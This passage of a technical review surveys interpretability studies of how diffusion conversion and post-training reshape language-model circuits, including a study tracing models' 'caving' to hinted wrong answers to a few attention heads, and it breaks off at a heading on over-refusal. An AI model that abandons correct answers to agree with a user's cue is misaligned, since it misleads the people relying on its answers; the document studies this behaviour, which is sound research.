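$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about a token given only the text before it, and the second is its uncertainty given everything except that token. A task counts as global if the gap between them is positive. The gap was −0.75 for the indirect-object task, −0.80 for greater-than, +0.42 for Countdown and +0.60 for semantic infilling.

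These values come from Dream, one of the models under study, so the criterion may partly reflect how Dream processes the tasks. The researchers repeated the test with LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from random weights, and the values had the same signs. The criterion therefore doesn't depend on Dream alone, but it still depends on diffusion models. The negative values are also suspicious, because additional context can't increase a perfect predictor's average uncertainty. A gap of −0.75 must come from errors in Dream's estimates, and a task whose answer is the last word should have given a value near zero.

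The overlap results fit the split in the LLaMA pair, where both causal tasks score higher than both global ones, but not in the Qwen pair. There, semantic infilling, a global task, has an overlap of 0.225, and indirect object identification, a causal task, has 0.193. The confidence intervals overlap, so infilling may not really be higher, but the split predicts that it should be much lower, and there is no sign of that.

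Comparing components gives a similar result. Among the 100 most important attention heads and MLP layers, Qwen and Dream share about 19 for the indirect-object task and 17 for Countdown, but 60 for semantic infilling and 68 for greater-than. Calling the indirect-object circuit "largely preserved" therefore overstates the overlap.

The overlap also depends on the cutoff of 1,000 edges. Kong and colleagues list the 30 strongest edges of each model for two of the tasks. LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA share 20 of these for the indirect object task and 3 for Countdown, in line with the paper's conclusion. Qwen and Dream share 3 for the indirect object task and 12 for Countdown, the reverse of their order at 1,000 edges. Most of the strong edges shared on Countdown run from late layers to the output, so the conversion may have kept the final steps and replaced much of the computation leading to them.

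Some changes appear on both kinds of task. The researchers passed the output of individual components through the model's output matrix to find which words each component makes more likely. On the indirect-object task, important components in Qwen and LLaMA strongly promoted personal names. This effect was weaker in the diffusion models, with a median score of 0.31 for Dream and 0.05 for DiffuLLaMA, compared with about 0.9 for both originals. Similar effects also weakened on the greater-than and semantic infilling tasks. This evidence is descriptive, and the output matrix is an imperfect way to read intermediate layers, but the results suggest that conversion spreads work over more components even where the work stays centred in about the same place.

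The split thus predicts the direction of the depth shift better than it predicts which edges survive. Greater-than is a partial exception even for depth, since its centre of gravity moved 4 to 6 layers earlier although it is a causal task.

### What Dream keeps from Qwen

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B by computing the cosine similarity between the states of neighbouring layers at the same position. A value near 1 means a layer hardly changes the direction of the residual stream.

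In LLaDA, this similarity stayed above 0.95 in layers 1 to 13 and was lower in later layers. Qwen and Dream had no such plateau, and their curves followed each other closely through the whole network. The researchers use the term "initialization bias" for this lasting effect of the starting weights.

They found the same grouping when they compared neighbouring tokens within a layer. In Qwen and Dream, the state changed considerably from one token to the next at every depth, a pattern they call recency bias. In the first half of LLaDA, the similarity between neighbouring tokens was mostly above 0.9, and recency bias appeared mainly in the later layers. Rows of identical mask symbols would produce similar states, but they can't fully explain LLaDA's high similarity because Dream also receives mask symbols.

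The researchers then tested whether the similar layers were redundant by skipping them. They skipped each model's most similar layers, but never two adjacent ones. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two coding benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
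|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Dream-7B-base | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85% | 43% | 5% |

On GSM8K, skipping six layers reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.74 and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.04. LLaDA has 32 layers and the others have 28, but this makes little difference, since skipping just four layers reduced Qwen's accuracy by more than half.

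Goel and colleagues describe Dream as intermediate and suggest that diffusion training partly restructured it. Their suggestion depends on comparing base Dream with instruction-tuned Qwen. When both models are instruction-tuned, Dream tolerates the loss of layers no better than Qwen, and it does worse with four layers removed. Dream therefore behaves like its parent model in this test more clearly than the paper claims.

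This is good evidence that initialization matters, because Dream and LLaDA both learned by denoising with full attention and still differ greatly. It is weaker evidence for the paper's other claim, that the diffusion objective causes the redundancy in LLaDA. That claim depends on a single model, which differs from Qwen in many ways besides its objective. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA's developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens of proprietary data. Qwen was trained on 18 trillion. A model trained on so much less data might have more redundant layers whatever its objective.

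Dream may also have stayed so close to Qwen because it had little further training. It was trained on 580 billion tokens, about 3% of what Qwen had already received. Weller and colleagues' encoders and decoders had a similarly small share of extra training, and they kept most of their original strengths after a change of objective.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies measure different things. Goel and colleagues compare each layer with the next layer of the same model, so two models can have identical curves even if their layers write entirely different content. Their measure also averages over everything in the residual stream, most of which is unrelated to any one task.

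An important change in routing can have little effect on the cosine similarity between layers. Suppose a state has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the states before and after the addition is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995. If training moves this addition from layer 17 to layer 5, the similarity changes by only about 0.005 at each of the two layers, yet the answer to a Countdown puzzle might depend entirely on that vector. EAP-IG has the opposite bias because, like all patching methods, it does not measure the processing that both prompts share.

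A conversion method that deliberately preserves the geometry supports this reading. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, converted Qwen3 models with an additional loss that keeps the state at every layer and position close to that of the frozen original:

$$L = L_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big)$$

with the cosine term averaged over layers and positions and $\lambda = 10$. The original model reads the complete text, while the new one reads the text with tokens hidden. On HumanEval, the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the one with 1.7 billion, compared with the same conversion without this loss.

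A network can therefore learn to generate in a new way while its states stay close to the old ones. Peng and colleagues also froze the embeddings and all MLP layers without losing quality. That left mainly the attention weights to change, and these control which positions exchange information. They did not trace any circuits, so their experiment is only indirect evidence that the routes changed.

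The two findings lead to different predictions about the effects of removing layers. If Dream solves Countdown mostly in its early layers, then removing late layers should hurt it less than it hurts Qwen, and removing early layers should hurt it more. On indirect object identification, removing the same layers should affect both models similarly. Goel and colleagues tested general mathematics and coding, and chose which layers to remove separately for each model. Testing both models on Kong and colleagues' four tasks with the same layers removed would show whether the circuits Kong and colleagues found can be used to predict the effects of removing layers.

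### Separating the objective from the attention mask

Neither study isolates the effect of the objective. Kong and colleagues attribute their results to the conversion as a whole, because the attention mask, the data and the course of training changed along with the objective.

The attention mask has an effect separate from that of the denoising loss. Fu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data with a denoising loss but different masks. With full attention, average accuracy on six coding and mathematics tests fell from the original model's 41.8% to 19.3%. With a block-wise mask, which lets tokens attend to one another within blocks of 16 but is causal between blocks, accuracy was 28.2%. It reached 38.4% when each block could also attend to an uncorrupted version of the preceding text. Full attention also moved the weights further from their starting values, in both the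 attention and the MLP layers. Some of the apparent effect of diffusion training may therefore come from letting tokens attend to later ones.

Removing the causal mask only in part can help. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps the mask on the prompt but lets the tokens being filled in attend to one another in both directions. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 34.1 to 28.7 in a matched comparison. Like Fu and colleagues' accuracy scores, this result shows that the mask affects performance but does not show which routes it changes.

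Catruna and Radoi show the routes most clearly, in models small enough to trace by hand. They trained attention-only transformers with one to three layers from random weights on the same data, some as next-token predictors and some as diffusion models. They studied induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that followed it.

A next-token predictor finds a match in two steps. An early head records at each position which token came before, and a later head uses that record to find the match. The diffusion models learned this path and its mirror image, in which another early head records the token that comes after. To check that both paths worked, the researchers gave the model two possible sources, one matching only the left neighbour of the masked token and the other only the right. The model assigned almost equal probability to the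 two answers. Disabling either early head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the other head.

The diffusion models were no better than the next-token predictors at induction from left-hand context, which both can do. The researchers scored induction by how much the repetition raised the log probability of the right token. In the two-layer models, the next-token predictor scored 3.46. The diffusion model scored 2.23 when it could see only the neighbours to the left of the masked token, and 4.39 when it could see both sides. Its advantage came from the second path, which uses right-hand context and could not exist under a causal attention mask, whatever the training objective.

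If conversion does something similar in large models, Dream might keep Qwen's left-to-right paths and add new ones that carry information from the right. The overlap would then fall even if every old path remained, because new edges would push some old ones out of the top 1,000. Kong and colleagues' overlap scores can't distinguish such additions from replacements. Removing Qwen's original edges from Dream, first with the right-hand context visible and then with it hidden, would tell them apart.

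To separate the causes, researchers could train three copies of Qwen on the same data:

- The first continues with next-token prediction and a causal mask. Any change in its circuits comes from the data or from further training as such.
- The second learns to denoise but keeps the causal mask, so its difference from the first isolates the objective, along with the corrupted input that denoising requires.
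- The third learns to denoise with full attention, so its difference from the second isolates the mask.

A fourth copy, with next-token prediction and full attention, would be useless because each position could read the token it has to predict. *From AR to Diffusion* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues) describes a way to adapt next-token predictors to diffusion under strictly causal attention, so the second copy is feasible. If the second copy's centre of gravity on Countdown also moved to the early layers, the objective would be the likely cause. If only the third copy's did, the cause would be the mask.

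Testing whether LLaDA's redundancy comes from its objective would require a second large diffusion model trained from random weights, preferably alongside a next-token predictor trained on the same data. LLaDA's successor, *LLaDA2.0* (2025), has up to 100 billion parameters but is unsuitable because it was converted from next-token predictors.

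## Whether post-training builds new circuits or retunes old ones

Turning a next-token predictor into a diffusion model changes both what the network predicts and which positions it can attend to. Most post-training changes less. A chat assistant starts from its base model's weights, keeps the architecture and still generates one token at a time under a causal mask, so data is the only one of the four confounds that remains. But researchers disagree about what this kind of training does to a network's circuits.

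The more common position is that post-training retunes circuits built in pretraining. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found largely the same circuit in a base model and three of its variants.

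*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposing position that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by rewiring the connections between existing components. It argues that earlier studies missed the rewiring because they used tasks that the base model could already do, or fine-tuned on general data.

### The early evidence for retuning

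Jain and colleagues define a capability as a function $f$ whose output a linear readout can recover from some layer of the network. A wrapper is a function $g$ that fine-tuning adds, so that the model computes $g(f(x))$.

In one experiment, researchers used Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights, to build a network that counts one letter in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a second letter, on strings where the two counts always differed by a fixed amount. Suppose the old letter is "a", the new one is "b", and every training string has two more b's than a's. The network can get every training string right by keeping its old counter and adding 2 to the number of a's. On a string with three a's and one b, this shortcut gives 5 instead of 1.

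Jain and colleagues often traced such wrappers to a few components in the second half of the network. Pruning a few weights or neurons restored the old capability, as did a few steps of training on the original task. They also saw old capabilities return in models trained on artificial grammars and on simple children's stories. The pruning results are causal, but the networks were small and the fine-tuning tasks were closely related to what the networks already did.

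Prakash and colleagues gave the language model Llama-7B prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then ask what one of the boxes contains. They traced the model's ability to answer to 72 attention heads in four groups. Three groups pass along the position of the correct object in the list, and the fourth uses that position to fetch the object. To test this circuit in three variants of Llama-7B, they kept the same 72 heads and replaced each remaining head's output with its average.

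| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01. Patching the circuit's activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B also improved Llama-7B's performance, so the models' internal representations must still be compatible.

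The table supports retuning less fully than the paper's title suggests. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 0.16, but the original 72 heads account for only 0.06 or 0.07 of that gain. Goat and FLoat, the two models that improved, kept the original circuit and added to it. When Prakash and colleagues searched them for circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, roughly the original ones plus about a hundred more. The case for retuning is strongest for Vicuna, whose skill at the task hardly changed.

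### Tasks the base model cannot do

Wang and colleagues chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that pretrained models do badly on. The table shows Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on each kind before and after they trained all its weights on it.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
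| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

They saved checkpoints (copies of the model at successive moments of training) and ran EAP-IG on each, keeping the top 5% of connections. To measure how fast a circuit changes, they counted the components or connections that entered or left it between consecutive checkpoints, averaged these counts, and divided the average by the number in the initial circuit. For example, if a circuit starts with 1,000 connections, and 200 change between the first and second checkpoints and 100 between the second and third, the rate is 15%.

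Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers barely changed. On addition and subtraction, two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, also changed more in their connections than in their components. So did Pythia under full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other methods that train few weights.

Changes in connections also appear to show which layers need the most training. Wang and colleagues added extra trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most, then retrained the model. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they added the weights to five random layers instead. On number sequences, accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% for the random layers.

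The ratio of two or three is weaker evidence for new circuits because it partly results from how changes are counted. A component normally stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does. If a head loses ten of its 20 connections in the circuit and gains ten others, the count of changed connections rises by 20 and the count of changed components stays the same. Connections near the 5% cutoff also add to the total each time they cross it. The resampling test by Méloux and colleagues showed that circuits vary with the prompts even in an unchanged model. Wang and colleagues tested their circuits under altered prompts and found them much more stable in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model than in a randomly initialized one, but they did not subtract the remaining instability from the change between checkpoints.

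Pythia continued only 15.7% of the sequences correctly before training. A starting circuit that faithfully reproduces the model's behavior therefore gives mostly wrong answers, so it is hardly an earlier version of the circuit that gives correct ones.

The two studies are compatible because Prakash and colleagues examined a skill that the base model already had and that the new training data did not directly target, whereas Wang and colleagues examined skills that the model acquired during training on data made to teach them. Neither study isolates the effect of the training objective, since all the variants learned by next-token prediction on new data.

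### Eight heads behind four biases

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) follow one circuit through several stages of post-training, including preference optimization and reinforcement learning. They study models that give up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. A common explanation is that alignment training causes this behaviour, since human raters can prefer answers that agree with them.

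Gupta and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and four kinds of hint, which they call cues:

- The user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is B").
- The prompt attributes a fake earlier answer to the model.
- The prompt contains an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- An example earlier in the prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer.

A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued wrong option with it. Susceptibility is how much the cue raises that option's probability. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.35, susceptibility is 0.25, whether or not the model changes its answer.

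To find the heads responsible, they patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output from the same prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this restored, then patched the top eight together on other examples, although a fifth of Llama's test examples had also been used to select its heads. The eight heads reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, pooled over all four kinds of cue. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama and Gemma, heads selected on three kinds of cue reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by the fourth, so the biases do share heads.

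In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight heads reversed only 44% of the changed answers. No single head is essential. In four of five models, removing the best head lowered caving by at most 0.01 more than removing a random one. On open questions without answer options, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, compared with 5.4% for the best random set in Llama. The circuit may mainly choose answer letters.

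### Where the heads come from

If alignment had built cue-following into these heads, replacing their weights with the base model's should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned variant of Llama-3.1-8B. Query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to, and output weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. The caving rate was 0.80 before the change and 0.81 to 0.82 after it. Copying a whole attention layer or the heads' key and value weights made just as little difference. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell only from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.99.

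Copying the variant's first twelve layers into the base model raised caving from 0.21 to 0.90, and copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 0.57. This suggests that much of the difference between the two models lies in the input that reaches the heads. A transplanted head still gets its input from the receiving model, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training left the heads themselves unchanged.

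Prompt format explains much of the apparent effect of alignment. Researchers usually compare models in chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns and which many base models can barely handle. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version both answered correctly in chat format, the base model never caved and the instruct version caved on 48%. In plain text, the base model caved on 75% and the instruct version on 58%. Across six models from four families, tuning significantly lowered caving in plain text in four models and significantly raised it in one, OLMo-2-7B. The rise in OLMo-2-7B was not significant when the researchers scored generated text.

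A base model needs very little training to cave in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. On questions where the instruct version caves, the share of cued prompts answered with the cued option rose from about 0.2 to between 0.86 and 0.94. The share was 0.80 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on examples of computer code raised the share nearly as much. The same eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's instruct version reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers in the models tuned on assistant examples, while random heads reversed at most 3%.

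Even without this training, placing eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving from 0.22 to 0.69, and patching six circuit heads reversed about half of the changes. The same text without the turn markers did not raise susceptibility. This is the strongest evidence that the circuit predates alignment, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The short fine-tuning seems mainly to teach the model to answer questions in chat format, and cue-following comes with that.

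### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

The later stages of post-training have a different effect. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are public training pipelines whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gupta and colleagues compared the last two checkpoints in 13 tests across five model sizes. Susceptibility rose during reinforcement learning in 12 tests, and 11 of those increases were significant. On cues of graded strength, it rose by 0.075 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.074 in OLMo-2-7B, but by only 0.015 in OLMo-2-13B and 0.031 in OLMo-2-32B.

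To find out what had changed inside the two smaller models, they exchanged attention patterns between the checkpoints. The swap exchanges the attention weights but not the content that the heads copy, which makes it a fairly direct test of routing. It works as follows:

1. Run one checkpoint, the donor, on a prompt. Save the attention weights of every head at every position in six middle layers (10 to 15 in Tulu, 12 to 17 in OLMo).
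2. Run the other checkpoint, the receiver, on the same prompt. In those six layers, overwrite its attention weights with the donor's.
3. Let the receiver compute everything else with its own weights, including the content that the heads copy, the MLPs and all other layers.
4. Do this with and without the cue, and calculate the receiver's susceptibility.
5. Exchange the roles of donor and receiver and repeat.

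With $S$ for susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{receiver}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{receiver}}}$$

Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the reinforcement-learning checkpoint 0.36. If the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.34 with the reinforcement-learning checkpoint's attention, then $M$ is 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67.

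When the cue was a suggested answer, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. For two other kinds of cue, the swap moved 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases where the checkpoints differed measurably.

The first control test failed in Tulu. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the middle layers must move more than twice as much as any control set that excluded the middle layers and the layers with "reader" heads, which attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. But two random sets in Tulu moved 63% to 74%, and both happened to include layer 17, which holds the most important of the circuit's other heads. For each pipeline, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that also excluded layer 17, and each moved less than 30% in either direction.

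The control is weaker because the researchers excluded a layer after seeing its effect, and they found the problem on the same questions that they used for the new test. Still, the failure shows that the difference is not confined to the six layers, although it does seem confined to the region around the circuit. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68%, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. The shares for layer 17 alone and the middle layers alone add up to more than 100%, so the two regions probably act at successive points on one path. In all, the study did not meet thirteen of the rules it set in advance. The paper lists all thirteen, but the log that records the rules has no external timestamps.

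The reader heads don't account for the change by themselves either. Their attention to the cued letter rose during reinforcement learning in both pipelines, at least on the graded cues, so an attention map would have pointed to the wrong heads. When the researchers adjusted the readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint, Tulu's behaviour didn't move towards that checkpoint at all, and OLMo's moved less than halfway.

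Further experiments swapped the queries, keys and values separately. An attention head compares a position's query vector with the key vectors of other positions to set how much it attends to each, then copies content from their value vectors. In OLMo, swapping only the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference. In Tulu, queries moved 46% to 50%, keys 35% to 45% and values 33% to 38%. The shares need not add up to 100%. Reinforcement learning thus mostly changed which positions OLMo's middle layers attend to, but in Tulu it also changed the content those layers copy.

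The saved patterns depend on everything the donor computed in earlier layers, so the swap shows where the difference takes effect but not which weights training changed. It also covers only one pair of checkpoints per pipeline and fewer than 60 questions per pair.

Susceptibility did not rise at 70 billion parameters, where it changed by −0.001, with a margin of 0.002. This null result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in large models, because the released 70B update changed the weights 45 times less than the 8B update did.

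It is also unclear how much of the rise at 8B comes from the objective. The reinforcement-learning stage also added new prompts and more training, and the comparison has no control model that continued preference optimization for as long. The whole recipe seems to matter more than this one stage. Meta's instruct model, which starts from the same Llama base as Tulu, was 0.15 to 0.16 less susceptible than Tulu's final checkpoint. That gap is about twice the largest change from Tulu's reinforcement-learning stage.

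### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Models often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning also preserves more of the model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model that they call the base, to answer science questions.

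They identified circuits by learning a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each attention head $h$. The head's output becomes a mixture of its values on two prompts, for example two chemistry questions about different molecules:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

Here "base" means the original prompt, not the base model. Training pushes the $m_h$ towards values that produce the second prompt's answer, and a penalty on their sum should keep the circuit small. The heads whose $m_h$ ends up near 1 form the circuit.

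Even with the size penalty, the circuit in the original model had 297 heads, just over half of the 576 in the network. Circuits this large share many heads even when they are unrelated. A random set of 265 heads would contain 46% of any other set on average, because it contains 46% of the network's heads. The last column of the table gives this chance level.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Original circuit kept | Expected by chance |
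|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The supervised model's circuit overlaps with the original hardly more than a random selection of heads would. Either supervised fine-tuning almost completely reshuffled the circuit, or the search picks many heads nearly at random. Repeating the search on the unchanged original would help distinguish these explanations, because a stable method should recover nearly all 297 heads. The reinforcement-learning model's overlap is clearly above chance, so the difference between the two models may be real. A training plot in the same work gives different figures, 59.0% and 72.5%, for models that learned the science task well.

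A larger problem is that the paper may not have tested the two methods separately. According to its method section, the researchers trained the supervised model further with reinforcement learning. If so, the circuit in the table's second row comes from a model that received both kinds of training, yet it is closer to the original than the circuit after supervised training alone. Reinforcement learning would have had to restore heads that supervised training had removed from the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest such a recovery because retention rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second pass through the data. But their plot of retention shows both models starting at 100%, which doesn't fit a model that began where supervised training ended. Training two copies of the original model, one with each method, would remove the ambiguity.

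*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each pair consists of a supervised model and a further-trained version of it. Three of the further-trained versions were trained with online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it generates, and the fourth with DPO.

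The researchers used a form of edge attribution patching that estimates how much the loss would change without each connection. If $W_e^{(k)}$ is the score of connection $e$ on problem $k$, with $n$ problems and $E$ connections, the activation intensity is

$$\frac{1}{nE}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big|W_e^{(k)}\big|$$

They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few connections have extreme scores and the rest are close to the average. The table shows results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the longest stretch of answer text they analysed.

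| Model | Further training | Change in intensity | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | online reinforcement learning | +13% | 402 | 249 |
| Mistral | online reinforcement learning | +20% | 316 | 218 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 781 | 673 |

In the models trained with online reinforcement learning, influence became stronger on average and less concentrated in a few connections. There were exceptions, especially in analyses of short stretches of text. On college-level problems, DeepSeek-Math's average influence fell at three of the four lengths. Zhang and colleagues attribute the main pattern to the varied answers a model samples during online training, which may reinforce connections that a fixed set of examples leaves unused. Changing the randomness of the sampling had the effect they expected.

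This broadly agrees with Rojas Nunez and colleagues, who describe reinforcement learning as spreading adaptation over many heads. However, the evidence is about distributions rather than routes, and two models could have the same intensity and kurtosis while relying on entirely different connections. Each model also processed its own answers, so the texts differed along with the weights. The only DPO pair comes from a different model family than two of the three others, and no supervised model received the same amount of additional supervised training. Any of these factors, as well as the objective, could contribute to the differences.

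### Output drift and internal change

One explanation for the better memory of reinforcement learning is that it keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original. Researchers measure the distance as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\big]$$

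where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one. If the original gives two answers equal probability and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. It is zero if the probabilities are the same.

In the experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning model had the larger divergence, yet it kept more of the original circuit and forgot less. The doubts about their circuits apply here too. But regardless of this experiment, a model that becomes more confident can have very different output probabilities while using the same heads as before. Gupta and colleagues, for example, added a single vector to the Llama base model's residual stream at one layer and one position, without changing any weights. This raised the share of cued prompts answered with the cued option from 0.18 to 0.87, above the supervised model's 0.78.

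The reverse can happen as well. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split what each layer of a fine-tuned model writes into two parts. The pretraining part is what the base model's layer would have written given the same input $x_l$, and the fine-tuning part is the rest:

$$\text{FT}_l = f_l^{\text{tuned}}(x_l) - f_l^{\text{base}}(x_l)$$

If these additions are small in every layer, the final states of the two models must be close, but the final states can also be close when the additions are large. For example, fine-tuning might make layer 10 add a vector to the residual stream and layer 20 subtract it. The next-token probabilities at that position may then be unchanged, even though every layer in between works with a different state. The vector can also influence later tokens, because other positions may read it before layer 20 removes it. Similar outputs are poor evidence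 of similar routing because, as Nuti and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can alter a model's hidden states considerably without visibly affecting the next token.

### Same circuit, different routing

The dispute is partly about what counts as a circuit. If a circuit is a set of components, most of the evidence favours retuning, because the same heads usually remain important after post-training. If it is a set of connections, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, the same model can appear to have a new circuit. "Same circuit, different routing" is a useful description when the same heads do the same jobs but earlier layers change how much information those heads take from each position.

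So defined, the claim makes three testable predictions about a base model and its variant:

- The base model's circuit reproduces the variant's behaviour without any adjustment.
- Giving the variant the base model's weights for the circuit's heads leaves the behaviour unchanged.
- Exchanging attention patterns between the two models moves the behaviour.

No pair of models has passed all three tests. Prakash and colleagues ran the first on Llama-7B and its variants. Gupta and colleagues ran the second on base and fine-tuned models, but ran the third only on checkpoints from two later stages of training.

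The description is incomplete for Goat and FLoat, which recruited about a hundred additional heads, and for Tulu, where the content that the heads copy changed along with their attention. It doesn't apply where no small set of heads explains the behaviour, as with cue-following in free-form answers, because no circuit has been identified that could have stayed the same. It also doesn't apply if the base model lacks the skill, because there is then no working circuit to reroute.

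That last case would be the most informative to test. Researchers could take a Pythia model fine-tuned to continue number sequences and restore the heads in its circuit to their weights from before fine-tuning. If accuracy stayed near 90%, fine-tuning would have taught the model a new skill by changing the inputs to existing heads. If accuracy fell back towards 16%, the skill would have required changes to the heads themselves.

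## Three ways of training refusal

Base models seldom refuse harmful requests, and developers can teach refusal in several ways from the same starting weights. Refusal is therefore a good test of what the training objective changes inside a model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example answers, including refusals of harmful requests.
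- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) used answers that begin with a written argument about whether the request is safe.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is the next-token loss on the preferred answer plus a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.

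They conclude that the training method, and not just the data, reshapes how a model computes refusal.

### How far the comparison isolates the objective

SFT and Ra-SFT both minimize the next-token loss, so they have the same objective in the sense used here, but they differ in the text that the model learns to produce. Only ORPO changes the loss, and its training data also differed. For SFT and Ra-SFT, Nguyen and colleagues used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, apparently without the Alpaca prompts. With three passes in batches of 128, ORPO made about 262 updates and each of the other methods made about 469.

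A simple control would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. ORPO without its penalty is ordinary SFT, so running SFT on only the 11,179 preferred answers would have shown what the penalty adds.

Qwen's starting point is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues describe all three starting models as base models, but they turned Qwen's thinking mode on for Ra-SFT and off for the other methods. Post-training adds that mode, so their Qwen3-8B may already have learned to refuse some requests.

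### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

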